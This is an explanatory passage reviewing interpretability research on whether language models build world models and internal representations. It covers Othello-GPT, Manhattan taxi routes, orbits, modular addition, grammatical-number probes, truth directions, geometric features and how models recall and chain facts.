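They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move the model predicted and each legal move it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change to the activations. Li and colleagues had already got a similar result with a more complicated method, which also worked for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59). The model could not have remembered the right moves for those boards from its training games.

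Othello-GPT is therefore one of the clearest cases of representation in a neural network. It meets the information condition and the use condition, and it also has a capacity for error. A state that encodes "mine" for an opponent's disc is a mistake because training kept the weights that led to legal moves, and the network finds such moves partly by tracking the discs.

The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board and reached up to 99% accuracy on a test of "unsupervised grounding". They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies provided that models learn to represent the board.

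### Many small rules in place of one

A programmer would write the rule for capturing discs once and apply it after every move. Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time like this, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

In 2024 four researchers reported on the forum LessWrong that Othello-GPT had instead learned "a bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules of thumb rather than one compact algorithm. One rule might be that if a player has just taken D5 and already has D3, and there is a disc on D4, then D4 now belongs to that player. Such a rule is correct but covers only one short stretch of the board, so the network would need a great many of them.

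Nanda and colleagues had seen hints of this. From about the middle of a game, Othello-GPT often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Late in the game most squares are full and an empty one is likely to be legal, so simple cues may be enough. But altering the network's internal board in the second half of a game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors per position compared with 1.99 without the alteration. The network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

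The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board still holds, because the network uses its patchwork of rules of thumb to work out which discs are where. But the patchwork limits what the network can do with new cases, since it works only where training has supplied a local rule that fits. A symbolic program that encodes the capturing rule once can apply it to any position, or to a larger board.

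### A street map that doesn't hold together

A network can get almost every step right and still have learned very little. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Its illegal moves appear only in sequences long enough to fill a column.

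The researchers therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead. They apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them:

- *Sequence compression*: if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. Two routes to the same street corner, for example, leave a driver with the same choices.
- *Sequence distinction*: if two sequences lead to different states, some continuation is possible after one and not the other. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's continuations that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model gets right.

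To apply them, the team turned the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan into routes through a map of 4,580 intersections. Each route was a list of compass directions. They trained some transformers on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and some on random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
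|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route required it. Some streets on the resulting map were labelled northwest but ran east, and some would have needed flyovers to cross others. To test whether random errors could explain this, the team added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

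The problem appeared in practice when the researchers forced detours. When they replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%. Replacing 10% of turns lowered it to 6%. The random-walk model was much more robust, producing valid routes 97% of the time even when the researchers replaced half its turns with random legal ones.

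The compression test is strict, so a score of 0.10 doesn't mean that nine-tenths of the map is wrong. The researchers sampled 30 long continuations after one route, and the model failed if it gave any step in any of them a probability below 1% after the other route. But the detour results show that the weakness was real. A probe could find the taxi's position in the shortest-route model nine times out of ten, so the detour results also show how little a successful probe can establish.

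Othello-GPT did very well on the same tests, scoring 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. A version that Li's team had trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the moves at random, 97% of Othello-GPT's games stayed legal, compared with 1% for the championship version.

Models may learn the rules better from random play because it reaches positions that good players avoid. The amount of data could also explain the difference, since there were only about 140,000 championship games. But the taxi experiment suggests that variety matters more than quantity, because the traffic model scored about the same as the shortest-route model despite being far larger and training on ten times as many routes.

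### Kepler without Newton

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet,

*F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits has made the same step. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect.

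Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, uses the network's predictions rather than its activations. The researchers train the network a little further on a small new task and look at what it predicts for the cases they left out. The answers in the new task depend only on the true state of the world, which here means the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had learned to use these quantities would give similar answers for similar states and different answers for different ones, but the orbit model did neither reliably.

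For a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, and its predictions were poor. They then took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each sample. The program found five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on predictions from a simple method that was given the true state, so the search procedure did not cause the failure.

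The team also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet with 10 of its 450 force values, and asked them to fill in the rest. The models mostly did badly, though such models can state Newton's law. This resembles the gap between defining a concept and using it, but the prompt didn't say the numbers were forces, so the models first had to recognise the problem.

The method's results for Othello models are less favourable than the taxi study's. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to report the whole board, it often got discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had apparently learned to group positions by their legal next moves, which were all that its training rewarded. Even so, learning to predict moves helped with other questions about the board, raising a transformer's accuracy at identifying which colour had more discs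 from 75% to 96%. The model therefore had information about the board that it could use for a new task, even if it didn't mainly group positions by the full board.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to the way the data represented space. Vafa's team had cut each axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring positions were no more related than any other two. Liu and colleagues examined the finished model and found that it had only partly learned which bins were close together, so its internal representation of a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud. Gravity depends on distance, and a network can't work out the force without working out distances first.

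Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors. What it learned then depended on how much of the past it could use. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, their linear probes gave these results:

| Past positions available | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
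|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's method needs only two positions, which give a planet's location and speed. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. The Keplerian model also predicted orbits better, because fitting a curve to many points makes its predictions less sensitive to noise.

Probes alone don't establish that either model computes its predictions in this way. Liu's task was also easier in that every planet orbited the same sun, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position, whereas the masses in Vafa's data varied. And limiting the model to two positions builds part of the answer into it, as the researchers intended.

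The reply still changes what the original failure means. Ellipses correctly describe orbits, so a network that relies on them has a world model, though one that wouldn't help it predict the path of a rocket with its engine on. Whether a world model is coherent therefore depends partly on what it is used for. The random-walk taxi model was good enough for most detours but not for drawing a map, and Othello-GPT follows the rules almost perfectly but is less accurate about the position of every disc.

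### Adding on a clock

At least one small network has learned a compact general method for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers trained the network on some of the possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

At first the network memorises the training sums and fails on the others. Then, after a long period in which more training seems to achieve nothing, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises sharply. Researchers call this "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a network's measured complexity often rises while it memorises and falls as it starts to generalise, which suggests that a short rule has replaced a long list of memorised answers.

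In another study from 2023, Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart and found that it adds by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°, so the network can store an hour as the cosine and sine of its angle. Nine o'clock is at 270°, which gives (0, −1), and five hours is a turn of 150°, which gives (−0.87, 0.5). To combine two angles *a* and *b*, the network needs only two identities from school trigonometry:

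cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

The first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is two o'clock, so the sum wraps past twelve without a special rule.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point. Two o'clock, the right answer, scores 1, but one o'clock and three o'clock each score 0.87. The network separates them more clearly by using several clocks that run at different speeds. On a second clock, where each hour is a turn of 150°, two o'clock again scores 1, while its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for two o'clock and 0 for its neighbours.

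The rotations work for every sum, unlike a table of memorised sums. They resemble a rule in a symbolic program much more than anything in Othello-GPT does, although nobody wrote them and the network stores them only as weights.

### From small worlds to the web

A single success in a small world is enough to refute a claim that something can't be learned. Othello-GPT shows that training on prediction alone can produce a working representation of things the data never describe. Researchers can use the same approach with language by controlling a model's training data. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 experiment with models trained only on sentences whose subject is next to the verb. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated them. This counts against the idea that grammar can't be learned from data even in principle, though it doesn't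 show that children learn it that way.

Failures are harder to generalise from, because each shows what one network learned from one set of data, and a different network might do better. Vafa's orbit model didn't learn Newton's law, but Liu's team got a very different result by changing how the model received positions and how many of them it could use.

It is also unclear how far the successes carry over to a model trained on the web. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million accurately recorded games that all followed one set of rules. Web text covers many subjects, some of them sparsely, and includes mistakes and lies. It also resembles championship games more than random ones, because people write for a purpose and leave out what they take for granted. If variety in the data made the random-play models coherent, a language model may have a good world model for some subjects and a poor one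 for others.

In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, from 2023, solved every puzzle whose clues determined who sat where. But it scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of statements and rejected the same clue after an equivalent set.

A language model may also do arithmetic in an unfamiliar way. Vafa and colleagues report that a 2024 study of language models doing arithmetic also found a bag of heuristics. The rotations in the small network show that a transformer can learn a general method for adding, but they don't show that a large language model uses one.

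## Reading and altering what trained language models encode

With Othello, researchers could check a model's activations against a complete record. They have no such record for a model trained on the web, but they can still pick one property they know how to label, look for it in the activations and change it. Grammatical number is a popular choice because nouns are easy to label as singular or plural and the verb immediately shows whether the change worked.

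### Singular and plural, step by step

In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the verb has to agree with "author", although "teachers" is closer. To find out whether a model encodes the number of the subject, researchers run thousands of sentences like this through it and save the activations at the subject, a vector *x*, along with the correct label. They then train a linear probe, which computes

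score = *w* · *x* + *c*

by multiplying each number in *x* by a weight from *w*, adding up the results and adding a constant *c*. Training adjusts *w* and *c* until plural subjects get positive scores and singular ones get negative scores. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations meet the information condition.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) applied a probe to BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. At every layer, the probe removed nearly all the uncertainty about whether a noun was singular or plural. At the position of a missing verb, the lowest layer contained no information about number, because a blank looks the same in every sentence. That information built up over the first seven layers.

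Testing the use condition means changing the activations. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations. Let *d* be the vector of length 1 that points that way, and suppose that *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and that the activations for "keys" are (2, 1). The strength of "plural" in "keys" is then *s* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. To change it, researchers use

*x* → *x* − *αsd*

With *α* = 1, the new vector is (0.8, −0.6), which has a strength of 0, so the change has erased the grammatical number. With *α* = 2, it is (−0.4, −2.2), which has a strength of −2, so it encodes singular as strongly as the original encoded plural.

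Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, applied this method to BERT with eight directions and *α* = 5. BERT normally chose the right verb 91.7% of the time. After they altered every word's activations at layer 8, it chose the wrong one 84.6% of the time. Damage alone would have lowered its accuracy to about 50%, so the change had largely reversed the encoding of singular and plural. The same change to words other than nouns and verbs didn't make BERT any worse at predicting them, whereas altering eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts words, by about 53.

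Information about whether a subject is singular or plural is sometimes held in more than one word. When the subject was the only clue to its number, altering it alone in the early layers reversed the number of almost every verb. But in "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular, and altering the subject alone had no effect. Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT uses different directions for the number of nouns and the number of verbs. Erasing the verb direction from a noun, or the noun direction from a verb, did no harm. A knowledge base would probably use one symbol for "plural" in both nouns and verbs, but BERT has no single equivalent.

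The last step is to look at the model's mistakes. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied an older kind of network that reads one word at a time. Their best probe correctly identified the subject as singular or plural from the network's activations 91% of the time on average when the network went on to choose the right verb form, compared with 65% when it chose the wrong one. The error often started at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

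The researchers then adjusted the activations just after the subject to move the probe's reading slightly towards the correct grammatical number. This raised the network's accuracy on verbs from 78.1% to 85.4%. For example, after "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but with the adjustment "suggests" was clearly more probable.

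This result bears on the capacity for error because, if the function of these activations is to track the subject's number, some of the wrong verbs came from misrepresenting it. But the adjustment removed only about a third of the mistakes. Some of the others may have had a different cause, since the probe still read the right number in many of the sentences that the network got wrong.

### Larger models, and a false lead

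*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes this kind of work as preliminary evidence that language models represent syntax. The evidence now covers much larger models. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. He found that a single direction in the later layers of each controls subject-verb agreement. He measured how often a prompt with a plural subject got a higher score for plural verbs than a prompt with a singular subject. On this measure, 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every verb is reversed. The models scored at least 0.91 when he kept only this direction and at most 0.10 when he flipped it.

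For "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the direction cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman kept altering the direction while GPT-2 continued the American Declaration of Independence, the model wrote that all men "is created equal". Puzzlingly, removing the direction lowered the models' scores to 0.25 or less rather than to chance, so what remained in the activations favoured the wrong verb.

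Changing a model's output by altering a feature doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature that way. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders (second networks that break activations down into separate features) to look for grammatical number in Pythia-70m, a small language model. They found a feature that reliably produced plural verbs when they turned it up at the end of phrases like "The men that the dog sees". But when they left the model alone, the feature followed the number of "dog", and the model did not use it to make the main verb agree with "men". They concluded that researchers must also check whether a feature normally takes different values in sentences with singular and plural main subjects.

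Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that in Pythia and two larger models, nearly all the number features at the input were strong for plural nouns and weak for singular ones. Singular seems to be the default in these models unless something marks a noun as plural, much as flying is the default for birds in the penguin knowledge base.

### When the probe does the work

A probe is itself a trained network, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the model. For example, if "keys" appears often in the probe's training sentences, the probe can memorise that this word is plural.

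John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorising labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Keys" might be red and "author" blue. The model can't have encoded these labels, because the researchers made them up after it was trained, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its *selectivity*. Suppose a small neural network probe gets 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a linear probe gets 96% and 70%. The linear probe's selectivity is 26 points and the neural network's is 5, so the linear probe's result is much better evidence about the model, even though its score on the real task is slightly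 lower. They found that the more flexible probes then in common use were often not selective.

Lasri and colleagues mention a related difficulty. Under a weak assumption, a model's activations contain as much information as the sentence itself, so a powerful enough probe could recover from them anything it could work out from the text. This makes the information condition very easy to meet and is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes, which can compute little themselves.

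Even a selective probe doesn't establish what the activations represent. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's introduction for AI researchers, distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, such as a direction in the activations, from its *content*, such as the number of a noun. A probe finds a possible vehicle, but the content assigned to it comes from the researcher's examples. Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that examples never fully determine the content. An image classifier that appears to detect airplanes may be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars, and the same photographs would fit both descriptions.

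### Places and dates

A probe is less likely to predict a place's latitude and longitude correctly by chance than to pick the right one of two labels. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world. They trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates from the activations at the end of its name. They also trained probes to predict dates, including the years historical figures died.

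They scored the probes by *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. On names kept out of the probes' training, the best probes for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, reached about 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures. They did much worse on locations within New York City. More flexible probes were hardly any better than linear ones, which suggests that most of the information the probes could find was in a linear form.

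Places in one country tend to have similar activations, so a probe could do fairly well by learning roughly where each country is. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries or regions out of the probe's training. Predictions for the omitted places got considerably worse, but still tended to lie in the right direction relative to other places. Some of the map's details therefore came from the probes' own training, but not all of its layout did.

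The evidence that Llama 2 uses this map is weaker. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that respond to location or date, with weights that line up with the probes' directions. In some of their experiments, interfering with such neurons affected the model's predictions. But they didn't move a city on the internal map and check whether the model's answers about its neighbours, climate and language changed to match. Their main result concerns the information condition, though it goes beyond the similarity comparisons of the behavioural studies because the same weights have to place thousands of names correctly on one map.

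### The search for a direction for truth

Some researchers hope to detect when a model's output is false by reading its activations. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels by having it give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small networks on labelled true and false statements. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested both methods. Probes that did well on affirmative statements often did no better than guessing on negated ones, and sometimes did worse. A probe isn't detecting truth if it accepts "Penguins are birds" but rejects "Penguins are not fish", since both statements are true.

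Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that truth takes up two directions. Along one of them, true statements are always on the same side. Along the other, true and false swap sides when the statement contains a "not". In symbols,

*x* ≈ *m* + *τg* + *τpq*

where *m* is an average vector for the topic, *g* is the general direction and *q* is the one that depends on negation. *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose that *m* is zero, *g* = (1, 0) and *q* = (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative statements will tend to use the direction (1, 2), which separates them best.

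| Statement | Activations | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins are birds (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Penguins are fish (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Penguins are not fish (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Penguins are not birds (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe misclassifies both negated statements. Training a probe on both kinds of statement would give (1, 0), which classifies all four correctly. The failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported are therefore compatible with a direction for truth, and show that their probes had mixed it with something else.

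In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested whether models use such a direction. They took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Adding it to the activations for a false statement made Llama 2 more likely to label the statement as true, and subtracting it from the activations for a true statement had the opposite effect. A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text was a poor guide to truth, so the direction doesn't simply track how probable the wording is.

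Later work suggests that the result depends on the model. Yuntai Bao and colleagues reported in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that some models have no consistent direction for truth, and that more capable models have clearer ones, especially for statements involving negation. In models with a consistent direction, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on answers to questions.

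Räz's problem remains, however. Most of the statements in these studies concern simple facts that people rarely get wrong, so a direction that encodes what most writers believe would pass nearly all the same tests as one that encodes truth. Testing on common misconceptions would distinguish the two. Butlin's worry about text prediction also applies here.

### The linear representation hypothesis

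Number, location and truth all seem to lie along directions, and many researchers suspect that most features do. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form, it claims that a model's activations are approximately a weighted sum,

*x* ≈ *s*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>*

where each *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction for a feature and *s<sub>i</sub>* is its strength. The activations for "keys" in the earlier example were (2, 1), which is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6). If the first direction is for "plural" and the second for "made of metal", then "keys" is plural with a strength of 2 and metal with a strength of 1. Erasing the number left (0.8, −0.6), with the metal intact. The hypothesis also implies that adding a direction has much the same effect in any sentence, which is why Schiffman could reverse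 agreement throughout a whole passage.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) showed that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months as well. Each day is about 51° from the next, including Monday from Sunday. A single direction with strengths from 1 to 7 would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, although they are next to each other in time. When the researchers moved the activations to a different point on the circle, the models' answers to questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" changed accordingly.

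A circle lies in a plane, so any point on it is still a combination of two directions. The hypothesis can therefore still hold if a feature is allowed more than one dimension. But neither direction represents anything on its own. Halving one of Wednesday's two coordinates gives a point off the circle that may not correspond to any day.

There is evidence that general language models encode numbers in a similar way to the small network that added by rotation. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights and found that they arrange numbers in a helix. One part of the code grows steadily with the number, and the rest consists of circles, including one that repeats every 10 and so encodes the last digit. Patching points from the fitted helix into a model had much of the effect of patching in the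 real activations.

Curves can also be useful for quantities that don't repeat. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed width, a task that requires it to count characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, they report that the count lies on a curve that twists through several dimensions. Attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, which lets the model detect when the line is nearly full.

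The bend lets later parts of the network pick out a value in the middle of the range. If the count *t* lay on a straight line, the activations would be *td*, and any weighted sum of them would be *t* multiplied by a constant. Such a sum is highest at one end of the line, so it cannot be highest at 40 and lower at both 30 and 50. A weighted sum can have a peak at 40 if the activations lie on a curve that bends the right way. The bend also lets nearby values stay similar without making distant ones ever further apart.

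A single line is a poor way to represent categories that have no order. If mammals, birds and fish lay along a line, the middle group would be closer to the other two than they are to each other. At the corners of a triangle, all three can be equally far apart. Kiho Park and colleagues found shapes of this kind in language models in 2024. They also found that the direction separating animals from plants tends to be at right angles to the directions separating one kind of animal from another. A representation could therefore be moved from bird to fish without becoming any less animal.

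Other researchers describe the region that a concept occupies without assuming that it is a direction or a curve. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits each concept with a "capsule", a cone of directions cut off at a minimum and a maximum length. Capsules fitted to 50 examples each captured about 94% of new examples on average, but many also captured almost everything else. In tests with equal numbers of examples and non-examples of visual concepts, only 50% to 55% of the items inside a capsule were examples. The figure was 79% for words and groups of related words in one version of Qwen2.5, but only 57% for categories of meaning that people had labelled.

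Part of the overlap comes from the method of fitting capsules. A capsule must be large enough to include its most unusual example, and the fitting ignores non-examples. A probe learns from both examples and non-examples, and can draw a boundary between two concepts whose capsules overlap.

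## How models store and retrieve facts, compared with a knowledge base

Directions and curves in a model's activations can encode properties, such as whether a noun is plural or where a city is. A fact relates one thing to another, as in "Austin is the capital of Texas". In a knowledge base, this fact is a labelled link between two symbols, and a program can follow the link, combine it with others, reverse it or replace it. A language model can answer many of the same questions without these links, but it makes different errors.

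### Looking up a fact

To find the capital of Texas, a program goes to the symbol for Texas and follows the link labelled "capital". In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues asked whether language models could serve as knowledge bases too, since they can often complete a sentence that states a fact. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues suggested that the facts are in the MLPs, the small networks that transform each vector separately in every layer. An MLP adds this sum to a vector *x*:

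Σ<sub>*j*</sub> σ(*k<sub>j</sub>* · *x*) *v<sub>j</sub>*

Each *key* *k<sub>j</sub>* and *value* *v<sub>j</sub>* is a list of numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that roughly keeps positive numbers and drops negative ones. The better *x* matches a key, the more of that key's value the MLP adds. For example, a key might match the vector for "Space Needle" and have a value that makes "Seattle" more probable.

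Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, retrieve what they have stored. They gave each model about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They found three steps:

1. In the early and middle layers, the MLPs add information about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name.
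2. The vector at the end of the sentence takes in information about the relation, which here is ownership.
3. In later layers, attention heads use the relation to pick "Apple" out of the information that the name's vector has gathered.

To see what a name's vector contains, the researchers converted it into a list of probable words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical name also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the person or thing named. For the average of the name's initial embeddings, the share was about 4%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same layers cut it by less than 30%.

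In another experiment, stopping the end of the sentence from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In 68% of the sentences, the final answer was the top word in at least one layer's attention update. It ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's own vector, so the attention heads were selecting the answer and not just copying the most prominent word.

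Attention in these models uses only earlier words, so the vector at "Music" can't depend on the words after it. The model therefore has to gather information about the company before it processes the question. This is some evidence of a general-purpose representation, much like a concept that gives access to a body of information about its object.

Later studies complicate this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the end of the name. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that several mechanisms each contribute to the answer.

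A fact also doesn't seem to have one location. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to recall a fact. They let the vector for a name skip layers and filled the gaps with activations from a sentence about someone else. In their example, the vector for Angela Merkel can jump to layer 4 and then to layer 8, and the model still gives her mother tongue as German. If the vector jumps directly to layer 5, the model answers "English", because the activations in the gap came from a sentence about Bill Gates. Recalling most facts required several non-adjacent layers, and most facts also had at least one alternative route through other layers.

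### Chaining two facts

A knowledge base that links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin can give the capital of the state containing Dallas by following both links. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers built a replacement model that substitutes 30 million features for the MLP neurons. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers then calculated how strongly the active features promoted one another. The "Dallas" features promoted the "Texas" features, which combined with the "capital" features to promote "Austin". Another path led from "Dallas"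 to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

The replacement model is only an approximation, so the team checked these steps by changing the features in Claude itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and Claude names the capital of another state |
| Suppress "capital" | The features that prompt Claude to name a capital weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress the features that prompt Claude to name a capital | Claude completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
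| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a similar sentence about Oakland. Swapping them in for the "Texas" features gives the best evidence here, because Claude then used California just as it had used Texas, although the sentence still mentioned Dallas. The "Texas" features therefore meet the use condition, and they combine with a separate representation of capitals, as a concept should.

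The features don't combine completely freely, though. When the researchers swapped in places that were not US states, they sometimes had to make the new features much stronger to change the answer. In a knowledge base, "capital" works the same way for any symbol that has the link. The example is also a selected success, as Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

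Models often fail to combine facts they know separately, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), but writing out the steps helps. One likely reason is that a network's layers run in a fixed order. If the model works out "Texas" only in a late layer, it may already have passed the layers that could supply the state's capital. Once it has written "Texas", the word goes through all the layers from the start.

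### Running a relation backwards

A program can also follow a link in reverse. If a knowledge base records who directed a film, one general rule lets the program find the director from the film or the film from the director.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models trained on a fact in one direction don't automatically learn it in the other. They trained models further on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave the models the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more probable than a random one, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains. A fair test needs a valid inverse, however, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence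 doesn't always give one. For example, penguins are birds, but not all birds are penguins.

*DiffER* (2026) sets out a possible explanation based on the keys and values. A vector that matches a key retrieves its value, but the formula doesn't make the value retrieve the key. Training determines which direction the model learns. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama scored 0% on one reversal task, while GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models trained on both orders do almost equally well in both directions. It concludes that the failure comes from the order of words in training, not from an inability to grasp inverse relations.

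Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most things are rarely mentioned. A fact that appears only a few times may never appear in the other order.

Recent models show a much smaller gap between direct and reverse recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from their training and found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap. In multiple-choice questions, the reverse order was no harder, and for nine models it was easier. The study concludes that the models have the association in both directions but have more difficulty recalling it in reverse.

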